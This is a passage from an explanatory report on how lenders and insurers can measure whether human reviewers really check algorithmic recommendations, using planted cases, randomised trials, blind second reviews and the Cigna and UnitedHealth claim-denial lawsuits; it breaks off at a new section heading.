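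*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between how often people follow advice and how well they tell good advice from bad. The officer who overrides at random rejects 7% of the wrong recommendations and 7% of the right ones, which shows no ability to tell them apart. Officer A rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 4.2% of the right ones. If the bank urges its staff to challenge the model more, both rates may rise while the gap between them stays the same.

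A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that agreement with a recommendation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 bail hearings. In a random half, the judge saw a recommendation, based on a risk score, on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 76% of those hearings and in 70% of the rest, where the judge did not see it. The share of wrong decisions did not change.

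Lenders should also calculate both rates separately for different groups of applicants, because an average can hide the harm to protected groups that Sargeant and colleagues warn of.

### Why repayment data do not settle it

The table assumes that the bank knows which recommendations were wrong, but it usually doesn't, because it can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem. In the lending data behind *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), people from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of all applications but 19.7% of those that were funded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstates the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

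Refused applicants would not necessarily have behaved like accepted ones with the same data. The officer refused the customer at 9% because her employer was closing its local office, and most accepted customers at 9% have no such problem. Comparing her with them would therefore count a sensible refusal as a probable mistake. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a further complication of selective labels, which arises whenever the decision-maker sees information that the algorithm lacks.

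The outcome of an accepted loan doesn't show whether the individual decision was right either. If a borrower given a 9% chance of default does default, the model may still have been right, since nine in every hundred such borrowers would be expected to default. Lenders can learn how good their decisions are only from groups of cases, which they can compare fairly in three ways.

#### Assigning cases at random

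The most reliable method is to decide at random who judges each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this avoids the problem of selective labels even if a person makes every decision. For example, a firm could randomly split 2,000 applicants in the referral band in half and show officers the model's estimate for only one half.

| | Officer sees no estimate | Officer sees the estimate |
|---|---|---|
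| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 640 |
| Approved and defaulted | 50 | 48 |
| Approved and repaid | 550 | 592 |

If the bank had approved all 1,000 applicants in each half, some unknown number, R, would have repaid. Because the split was random, R should be about the same in both halves. Officers without the estimate refused R − 550 applicants who would have repaid, and officers with it refused R − 592, which is about 42 fewer whatever R is. Officers with the estimate also approved two fewer borrowers who defaulted, so they made about 44 fewer mistakes in total.

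The method assumes that the estimate affects repayment only through the decision to lend, so it fails if officers who see the estimate also change the size of the loan, as those in Zhejiang did. In that case the lender can compare profit per applicant. This doesn't require guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, because the lender earns nothing from them.

The lender should wait until the officer has collected the information before assigning files at random, because officers may otherwise put less effort into some of them. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes a test that did this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. A research assistant sat with each credit committee and used a random number generator to decide whether it would see an applicant's score. By the fourth month, the committees were also reaching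 decisions more often on files without a score, perhaps because they had learned from the scored files. Learning of this kind makes the benefit of the score look smaller than it is.

To measure what officers add to the model, the lender also needs a group of applications that software decides alone. In the example lender's band, an average review is worth €82.50 and costs €45. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the lender needs about 2,850 applicants in each group, or nearly four months of referrals, and then about a year for defaults to appear. Leaving 2,850 applicants without review costs about €107,000 in lost profit if the reviews work as assumed, but saves money if they are worthless. In the EU, the GDPR's limits on automated refusals also apply to the software-only group. If applicants in it ask for a person to review their case, the analysis should still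 count them in that group.

#### Comparing cases on either side of a limit

A lender that doesn't want to randomise can compare applicants just outside the band with those just inside it, as Khoei did with credit scores. In the example, it would compare applicants at 7.4%, whom software approves, with those at 7.6%, whom an officer judges.

This method changes no decisions and takes only the analyst's time, but it measures review where it is worth least, about €45 in the example against €120 at the cut-off. The comparison also needs a very large number of cases. With 150 applicants a month within half a point of the limit on each side, the example lender would need almost seven years to detect a gain of €45. The method fails if staff can move applicants across the limit, for instance by re-entering an income until the estimate drops to 7.4%.

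#### Approving a few applicants who would be refused

The third method is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model or the officer would refuse, and see who repays. At an estimated risk of 13%, the example lender expects to lose €180 on each such loan. A sample of 200 costs €36,000 and would measure the default rate only to within about five percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 13% from the 10% cut-off. Narrowing that to three points takes about 480 loans and €86,000.

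Smaller loans make the test cheaper. BancaMia gives very small loans to applicants with a high predicted risk to find out whether they repay. At €1,000 a loan, the sample of 480 would cost the example lender under €9,000, although someone who repays €1,000 might not have been able to repay €10,000.

A default also harms the borrower by damaging their credit record, so the sample should stay close to the cut-off and leave out anyone whose file shows that they cannot afford the repayments. The Consumer Credit Directive allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay.

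### Planted cases

Experiments with real loans take more than a year and measure only the overall result. A planted case is a file with a known wrong recommendation, put among the real ones, and it shows within a day whether an officer noticed the error. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, using Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

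*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. A checklist can confirm that officers have heard about automation bias, but only a test can show whether they catch errors. Tests take time and expertise, however, and it is unclear how often a firm must repeat them when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and testing where the answer is unclear. The case for testing is stronger for lenders, because they handle many similar files and can easily copy old ones to use as test cases.

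The error in a planted case has to be one that a careful officer could find, such as an income of €3,800 in the application when the payslip shows €2,800, or a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. An old loan that defaulted is not enough, because the recommendation to approve it may have been sound. Some planted cases should contain a wrong refusal and others a wrong approval. The lender also needs files that look odd but have a correct recommendation, because only these reveal needless overrides. If officers normally phone the applicant, a colleague has to play the applicant.

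#### How many are enough

If officers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate isn't necessarily 50%, since another 40 cases might have given 16 or 25. With a catch rate of p in n cases, the true rate probably lies within

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Planted errors | Caught | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 35% to 65% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 43% to 57% |
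| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

Halving the width of the range takes four times as many cases. Whether the extra precision matters depends on the lender's decision. In the example, no review pays for itself if officers use less than 37.5% of the information that contradicts the model. If the catch rate is a fair measure of that share, catching 20 out of 40 cases isn't enough evidence that the lender should review at all, but catching 100 out of 200 is. Even with 200 cases, the best band could be anywhere from 9.5%–10.5% to 8.6%–11.4%.

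The example lender could plant one error in every 50 referred cases, or 30 a month, and reach 200 in about seven months. The 200 errors would cost €9,000, at €45 each. If it planted an error in one of every five cases, it would finish sooner, but officers would soon expect errors and check more carefully than usual.

Two hundred cases shared among six officers come to about 33 each, too few to rank the officers. One who catches 20 could easily be no better than one who catches 14. The results can support a judgement about the team and its working conditions, but not decisions about individual bonuses.

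The lender should set the pass mark before the test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight can look compliant in hindsight. The FSB similarly prefers firms to set performance thresholds for models before they see the outputs.

### A second opinion and a first judgement

Planted cases test whether officers find errors that someone anticipated. A lender can check how officers handle ordinary files by having a second officer independently judge a sample of those files. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person sees the first decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. A parallel check prevents the first decision from influencing the second. Reviewing 5% of the example lender's referrals twice would cost about €3,400 a month.

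Suppose two officers each approve half of 100 files and agree on 70. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so much of an applicant's result depends on which officer reviews the file. Agreement on 95 would show that the officers were consistent, but they could still share a prejudice or both be copying the model. The second officer should therefore decide some of the files without seeing the model's estimate. When the two disagree, a risk officer can settle the case before the bank replies to the applicant. If the second officer works only from the first one's notes, the check tests the first officer's judgement but not the interview.

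If officers record their own decision before they see the model's recommendation, the lender can also measure how well they use the advice. Suppose an officer reviews 300 test files whose right answers the lender knows, and at first disagrees with the model on 60. The model is right on 45 of these, and the officer switches to its answer on 27, or 60%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls this share relative AI-reliance. The officer is right on the other 15 and keeps that answer on nine, which is also 60%. The paper calls this second share relative self-reliance.

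*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also includes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the officer changed to the model's answer. In this example it is 55% of the 60 disagreements. Like the override rate, it doesn't measure whether the changes were right. For officers who estimate a percentage, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", or how far people move towards the AI's answer. An officer who starts at 14%, sees the model's 9% and settles on 11% has moved three of the five points, a weight of 0.6.

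All these measures miss errors that the officer and the model shared from the start, so they cannot replace planted cases. Recording a first judgement may also change how people work. In one part of the Colombian trial, committees made a provisional decision knowing that they would see the score straight afterwards. They almost never changed that decision. Having a score still cut the share of files on which committees failed to reach a decision from 11% to about 6%, and in this part of the trial three quarters of the improvement came before they saw the score. Expecting to see it apparently made them work harder, and officers who know that somebody will compare their first answer with the model's may also work harder.

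### Time per case

Review times are easy to collect but easy to misread. BancaMia's committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on a file without a score, and they spent longer on files they failed to decide than on files they decided. A long review can therefore mean that the reviewers were careful, confused or interrupted.

Very short review times are more useful to a lender, because an officer who approves a file with six documents after 20 seconds has not read them. Comparing times across cases also helps, since an officer who spends as long on a simple file as on one with contradictory reasons is probably not using the reasons. A compulsory minimum time would make the measure unreliable, because officers could leave the file open until it had passed.

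### Fairness to staff and applicants

Secret tests give the most natural results, but staff who discover them may stop trusting the bank, and officers who suspect a file is fake may mistake a real applicant for an actor. The bank should tell officers and their representatives that it uses test cases, why, and who sees the results, without revealing which files they are. Once an officer has recorded a decision on a test case, the bank should immediately tell them that it was a test and what the error was.

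The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends planting errors regularly wherever this affects neither the operators' performance nor any individual. A test file with a planted error must not trigger a payment, a letter or an entry at a credit bureau. Reviewing it also takes half an hour of an officer's time, which the lender has to count in the workload. Nobody should falsify the recommendation on a live application as a test, because the applicant could be harmed if the officer misses the error.

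The EDPS also wants failures to lead to an analysis of their causes rather than a search for someone to blame. Officers who expect punishment for missing an error will override more often to be safe, so the lender will have fewer missed errors but more mistaken overrides.

Sampling also has a drawback for applicants, because the bank finds a mistake only after acting on it and may never find the same mistake in files outside the sample. When a check finds an error that could affect other applicants, such as debts assigned to the wrong person, the bank should search all its recent files for the same error.

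### Whether officers lose their skill

A lender may need its officers to judge without the model, for example when a recession makes its estimates unreliable. The best-known evidence that people lose this ability after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

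The study compared two periods without random assignment, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the patients differed in ways that affect detection. The doctors also found about as many growths per examination as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2% after losing it, a difference that chance could explain. Inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but had no significant gain after losing it. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change in either direction.

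Experiments outside medicine point more clearly to a loss of skill. Grace Liu's *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading, in which those who had used AI did worse and gave up more often once they lost it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and found that the later drop in performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves while the AI was available than on how often they had asked it for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that design can reduce how much people hand over to an AI, but that making them better than people who never had one is a further challenge.

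The studies used short tasks, and none tested loan officers. Officers who phone applicants keep practising their interviewing, which the model doesn't do for them. The ability to read a set of accounts is more at risk, because the model does that work before officers see its estimate.

The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing staff without the system. To do this without harming applicants, a lender can hide the estimate on about one referred file in 20, ask the officer for a decision, and show the estimate before the decision takes effect. The officers' initial decisions also provide the first judgements described above.

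A lender that wants to know whether officers' skill has declined needs to have tested them before launch, with enough files to tell a real decline from chance. If officers judge 75 of 100 test files correctly before launch and 67 a year later, chance could explain the drop. The same percentage-point drop with 300 files would be hard to attribute to chance.

### What to do when the review fails

The pattern of failures usually suggests what to change first.

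| What the tests show | Likely cause | First change |
|---|---|---|
| Officers miss errors that they could see only in an attachment | The screen hides the evidence | Link each reason to its document |
| Officers catch fewer errors when the queue is long | Workload | Fewer cases per officer, or a narrower band |
| Officers catch errors in a training room but not at their desks | Targets, or fear of overriding | Pay, and written authority to override |
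| Officers override often and are mostly wrong | They have no information beyond the model's | Show a yes/no signal, or leave these cases to the model |
| Officers miss errors affecting one group of applicants | Prejudice, or a flaw in the model | Correct the model, and check that group's refusals |

In the third pattern, managers or targets discourage proper review. This is easy to mistake for a lack of skill, but better training would have changed little in the following two cases. The EDPS describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many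 notices went out without proper review.

After any change, the lender should test again with new planted cases, since officers will remember the old ones. Narrowing the band is the quickest remedy because it can take effect the same day. It also gives officers more time for the remaining reviews. If the example lender's officers catch half of the planted errors, it should narrow the band to between 9% and 11% while it works on the cause.

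If two or three rounds of changes to the review make no difference, the lender should stop counting it as a safeguard. Risk officers would then rate the model as if nobody checked its output, and might cap the size of the loans it can decide or switch to a simpler model whose errors are easier to find. In the EU, the lender should treat the decisions as automated and give applicants the corresponding rights. Officers can still phone applicants to collect facts for the model.

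A review can also fail because reviewers have to intervene too often. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its developers have fixed it.

### Records for an examiner or auditor

American examiners will ask for proof that a bank's checks on AI keep working over time, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The bank needs records that let someone else repeat its calculations, because a written policy cannot provide that proof.

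| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, estimate and reasons on the screen, and documents the officer opened | What the officer knew when deciding |
| Decision, reason, time taken and a code for the officer | Whether overrides rest on facts |
| How the case reached the officer: band, random draw, exception or appeal | Whether the comparisons between groups are fair |
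| Every planted case, with its error, date, result and response time | The catch rate and its likely range |
| Pass marks, with the date on which the bank set them | Whether the bank chose them before seeing the results |
| Results of blind second reviews, including how the bank settled disagreements | Whether similar applicants get similar decisions |
| Both error rates for each group of applicants | Whether review harms one group |
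| Cases per officer per day, and training | Whether officers had the time and the knowledge |
| Failed tests, their causes, the changes made and the new results | Whether the bank acts on what it learns |

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for testing the review, because many loans default only after a year or more. The bank should keep the records until it knows how the loans turned out, and keep those of refused applicants for as long as privacy law permits. It can replace names with codes. The bank should also keep test results out of personnel files, or officers will have a reason to find out which cases are planted.

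## Applying this to insurance underwriting and claims

Insurers can test their reviewers in the same ways lenders do, by planting cases, hiding the AI's estimate on some files and assigning others at random. But insurers usually wait longer for outcomes, and a wrong decision on a claim hurts a customer who has already paid for protection.

### Price, delay and a promise already made

An underwriter can change the price, exclude a risk or raise the deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays), so the cases that deserve a person's time differ from those in lending. Suppose a model estimates that a small factory will cost its insurer €10,000 a year in claims, and the insurer charges €13,000. An underwriter who visits may find that the sprinklers don't work and raise the estimate to €14,000. At the current price, the insurer would lose €1,000 a year before its own costs. Or the underwriter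 may find excellent fire doors and lower the estimate to €6,000. A competitor that knows about the doors could offer €9,000 and take the customer.

Neither discovery would have led to a refusal, but both should change the premium. The example lender's interviews had no value for applicants far from the cut-off. In commercial insurance, however, a review can pay for itself at any level of risk if the premium is large enough to cover the cost of the visit.

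Mistakes in life insurance can take decades to show. Suppose underwriters override a model and accept 1,000 people in their forties at the standard price, which assumes two deaths a year. If the true figure is three, the insurer needs about 18 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer because death rates rise with age. Life insurers therefore depend more than lenders on planted cases and blind second opinions. Household insurers learn sooner, although one large fire can outweigh hundreds of policies without claims.

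Unlike in lending or underwriting, an insurer can gain by wrongly refusing a valid claim, because it keeps the money unless the customer objects. A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses the profit on the loan. The borrower can also try another bank, but a claimant can't buy cover elsewhere for a loss that has already happened.

### Straight-through acceptance and referral

A former underwriter writing for the software company SAS (2025) recalls that up to five people once handled a single American home policy: an agent, a processor, a screener, a property inspector and finally the underwriter. With straight-through acceptance, software accepts an application and sets the price without any of them, and refers only the cases that trigger a rule to a person.

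In life insurance, applicants answer questions about age, smoking and health, and the software accepts those who report nothing unusual. It refers an application to an underwriter if the applicant has diabetes, wants a very large sum insured or gives answers that don't match medical records. The underwriter may ask the applicant's doctor for a report, then accept at the standard price, add perhaps 50% to the premium, exclude a condition, postpone the decision or refuse.

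Health insurers work in a similar way where the law lets them consider an applicant's health. American insurers cannot consider it for most individual policies, so people there review health risks mainly when handling claims or through prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it.

In commercial insurance, software can price a simple risk such as a hairdresser's shop, while an underwriter handles a complex one such as a chemical plant and talks to its broker. Whether a case goes to an underwriter usually depends on the sum insured, the trade, past claims and the location. The trade journalist Curtis reports that automated decisions are spreading in commercial insurance and in specialty insurance, which covers unusual risks such as ships. The FSB says insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing their older rule-based systems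 with AI.

Referral by trigger has an advantage over a lender's referral band because the underwriter can see why the file was referred. An underwriter who sees "reported income too low for this sum insured" knows what to ask. But a trigger catches only what its designers foresaw, so someone should also read a random sample of the applications that the software accepted.

If an applicant forgets to mention a heart condition and the software accepts the application, the insurer may discover the omission only when the family claims, and then refuse to pay. Checking a sample of accepted applications in the first few weeks would let the insurer find some of these omissions and correct the price while the customer can still buy cover elsewhere.

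### Thin evidence on underwriters

Field evidence on how insurance underwriters use a model is far weaker than the evidence on loan officers. No published experiment appears to measure, in money, whether underwriters' overrides improve on a model's price. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (2026) told the FSB that most of the case studies in its June report came from banking and capital markets, and that insurance examples were limited. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020), one of the closest field studies, examined an AI tool for experts who help people choose a health insurance plan. Those experts advise customers and do not judge risks for an insurer, so the study provides little evidence about overrides.

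Practitioners offer advice but no figures. Karen Dayal, who runs commercial underwriting for Aviva in the UK and Ireland, recommends that analysts and underwriters share responsibility for results. She also recommends backtesting, which means comparing past predictions with what happened. Her advice comes from an interview published by hyperexponential (2026), a company that sells pricing software.

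An insurer can do this with cases where its underwriters disagreed with its model. Suppose the model expects a group of businesses to cost 30% more in claims than the average customer, but the underwriters think the businesses are average and waive the surcharge. If the group's claims later run 20% above average, the underwriters should have waived only a third of the surcharge. The comparison needs several years of claims from many accounts, since a single warehouse fire could reverse the result.

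Until insurers publish such figures, the lending studies are the best guide. A life underwriter who sees only the questionnaire and medical records has as little private information as the American car-loan underwriters. A commercial underwriter who visits the factory can learn new facts, as the officers in Zhejiang could. The incentive problem probably carries over too, since underwriters may have targets for new premiums and claims may arrive years later.

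### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to decide whether a patient's diagnosis justifies a treatment. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

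At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours of doctors' time. At six minutes each, they would have taken 30,000 hours. Nobody can open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were signing off on a list without opening the records, and the outcomes had been decided earlier, when somebody chose which diagnoses would justify each treatment.

Even if a test is never necessary for a given diagnosis, the doctor still has to read the patient's record to find out whether the diagnosis code is right and whether a second condition justifies the test.

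The patients suing Cigna allege, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the company's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. It also says PxDx played no part in denying the claims of three of the six original plaintiffs.

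At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge let some plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the judge did so because Cigna's own terms require a doctor to evaluate whether care is necessary.

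Two of the six plaintiffs remain after the parties agreed to drop another in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, records that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that its witnesses will also testify for a similar class action in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million people. No court has yet ruled on whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful.

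### UnitedHealth and the projected stay

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is more about what reviewers' employer rewarded than how long they spent on each review. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and projects how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

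His estate and others sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to refuse care that patients' policies covered. They also allege that patients won about 90% of appeals against such refusals, and that the company knew only about 0.2% of patients would appeal.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each employee's average, someone who gave one patient four more days would have to shorten other patients' stays to meet it.

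Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, part of UnitedHealth, as saying that staff use the tool as a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The strongest independent evidence comes from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The finding does not show how much of the rise the tool caused, because the company may have changed other practices at the same time.

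In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court must still determine whether they did.

The March 2026 order also shows which records a court may demand. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. It must also identify the members of its internal AI review board and produce records, going back to November 2017, on how care coordinators were paid, evaluated and disciplined. An insurer that cannot show how it rewarded its reviewers will struggle to prove that they were free to disagree with the tool. The court did not require UnitedHealth to reveal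 the tool's source code or the data behind it.

The case is still in its pre-trial phase. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether members can recover part of their premiums (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

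### What successful appeals can prove

The 90% figure describes only the refusals that patients challenged, though many people repeat it as the tool's error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives broader figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's own. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans reversed more than 80% of the denials that were appealed.

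Out of every 1,000 denials, then, about 120 led to an appeal, and 96 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the other 880 denials were wrong, so the overall share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of them were, to about 98%, if all of them were. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, and some win because their doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

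Unappealed denials raise the problem of selective labels, but an insurer can solve it more easily than a lender can. The patients' records still exist, so an independent doctor can judge a random sample of these denials. If the doctor finds that 80 out of 400 were wrong, the true error rate for all unappealed denials is probably between 16% and 24%. The insurer should then pay those 80 patients and look for others who were wrongly denied.

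### Rules for insurers

In its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, published on 6 August 2025, EIOPA tells national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, a scope discussed in William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems*. The Opinion therefore matters most for car insurance pricing, claims handling and fraud detection. Life and health insurers' pricing models will come under the AI Act's own oversight duties.

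In its opinion, EIOPA expects insurers to match human oversight and other controls to the risk of each system. It also wants them to define who is responsible for what (DLA Piper, 2025) and to apply the controls throughout a system's life. GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector* stresses that the opinion creates no new rules, and that EIOPA will check after two years, in August 2027, whether national supervisors apply the opinion consistently. EIOPA (2025) also plans guidance on specific AI systems.

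In the US, states regulate most insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, wrote a model bulletin on how insurers should govern their use of AI. It applies only in states that adopt it. Roughly half had done so by autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* puts the number at about 24.

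The NAIC has also developed a set of questions for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. NAIC minutes show that 12 states tested it from March to September 2026. They used their existing powers to examine insurers, and Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) warned companies that taking part could be mandatory.

Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) sets out three things for examiners to consider about human review under Version 7.0. Reviewers should have real authority to change a decision, and there should be evidence that they use it. They should have the experience to judge the tool. The insurer should be able to show that its process works, through measures such as how often reviewers override or escalate decisions. To these measures, an insurer should add the results of planted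 cases and blind second reviews.

The NAIC's working group planned to present this version for adoption at a meeting on 14 to 17 November 2026. Insurers should check the adopted text in each state, particularly what it says about simple models. Version 7.0 lets regulators leave out rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that they already see those models when insurers file their prices. That reasoning does not fit claims, because an insurer can use a fixed list that matches treatments to diagnoses to deny hundreds of thousands of requests without the list ever appearing in a price filing.

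California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review requests for care, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. The clinician has to consider the patient's own records and circumstances. The law would not settle the nH Predict case, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage plans.

Such laws do not guarantee a real review. Even by the plaintiffs' account of PxDx, Cigna's doctors made the denials, so a rule that only required a doctor to make the decision would change nothing. The useful part of these laws is the duty to consider the individual patient, which an examiner can test by asking how long the doctors took and which documents they opened.

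The rules may change again. California's insurance department opened a survey on AI in November 2026 and will hold a public workshop on 15 December, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards* (2026). Congress is debating whether federal law should override state rules on AI. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want states to keep control in areas they already oversee.

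### Which claims a person should judge

Some critics would stop reviewing individual decisions at this scale. Hlophe, who writes about finance in South Africa, argues that people should check a system's settings and overall results instead of clicking through cases they cannot examine. That would suit the list behind a system like PxDx, where one correction can help thousands of patients. But a policyholder whose contract promises a doctor's decision is entitled to one. An insurer can realistically provide this if it sends people only the claims that need their review.

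Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 500 are false or inflated. Its software would pay 9,000 claims, including 100 false ones, and refuse 1,000, including 600 valid ones. A handler who spends half an hour reviewing each refusal corrects 80% of the wrong ones but also pays 10% of the false claims the software caught. On claims the software would pay, a handler spots 30% of the false ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the valid ones. Each review costs €45.

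| Arrangement | Reviews a month | Cost | Valid claims refused | False claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | €0 | 600 | 100 |
| People review every refusal | 1,000 | €45,000 | 120 | 140 |
| The same, plus a random 10% of approvals | 1,900 | €85,500 | 129 | 137 |
| People review everything | 10,000 | €450,000 | 209 | 110 |

For claimants, reviewing every refusal works best in this example. It prevents 480 wrongful refusals, and 9,000 people get their money without waiting for a handler. Reviewing every claim makes those 9,000 people wait too and adds 89 wrongful refusals, because handlers sometimes find fault with sound claims. If handlers never made that mistake, the delay would be the only harm to claimants.

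Reviewing every claim costs the insurer €405,000 more and stops 30 more false claims, which is €13,500 for each extra false claim caught. That is worth paying for factory fire claims but not for broken phone claims. If the insurer kept only enough staff for 1,000 proper reviews and still sent them every claim, reviewers would have three minutes for each.

Automatic approval makes fraud harder to control because people who submit false claims can learn what the software pays without question, for instance anything under €500, and stay below that amount. Random checks catch only about three false claims a month in the example, but the insurer learns from them what its software misses, and they make it riskier to submit false claims under a known limit.

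Reviewing refusals helps only if handlers are free to reverse them. A loan officer who finds nothing new should follow the model. But an insurance customer has already bought the cover, so a claims handler should reverse the refusal and pay the claim unless they can name the policy term and the document that justify refusing it.

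## Reviewing credit files and alerts prepared by generative AI

A claims handler can compare a refusal with the policy and the medical record, because both exist independently of the software's recommendation. When generative AI prepares the case, the reviewer often starts from text the software wrote, which contains only the facts it selected.

A bank can test a credit score against actual defaults, but a credit memorandum, the document it uses to decide whether to lend to a company, contains dozens of statements and no single number to test. Any of these statements may be wrong, and the memorandum can mislead even if all of them are true, for instance by leaving out a lawsuit.

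A reviewer can catch an unsupported statement, such as a sales figure that appears in no document, by opening the source that the draft cites. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the original documents and look for what the draft lacks, which is the reading the software was meant to save. Retail Banker International reports that the Federal Court of Australia, in a case about money-laundering compliance, warned against using language models to summarise large documents for legally responsible people unless human judgement validates the result.

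### A loan to a packaging company

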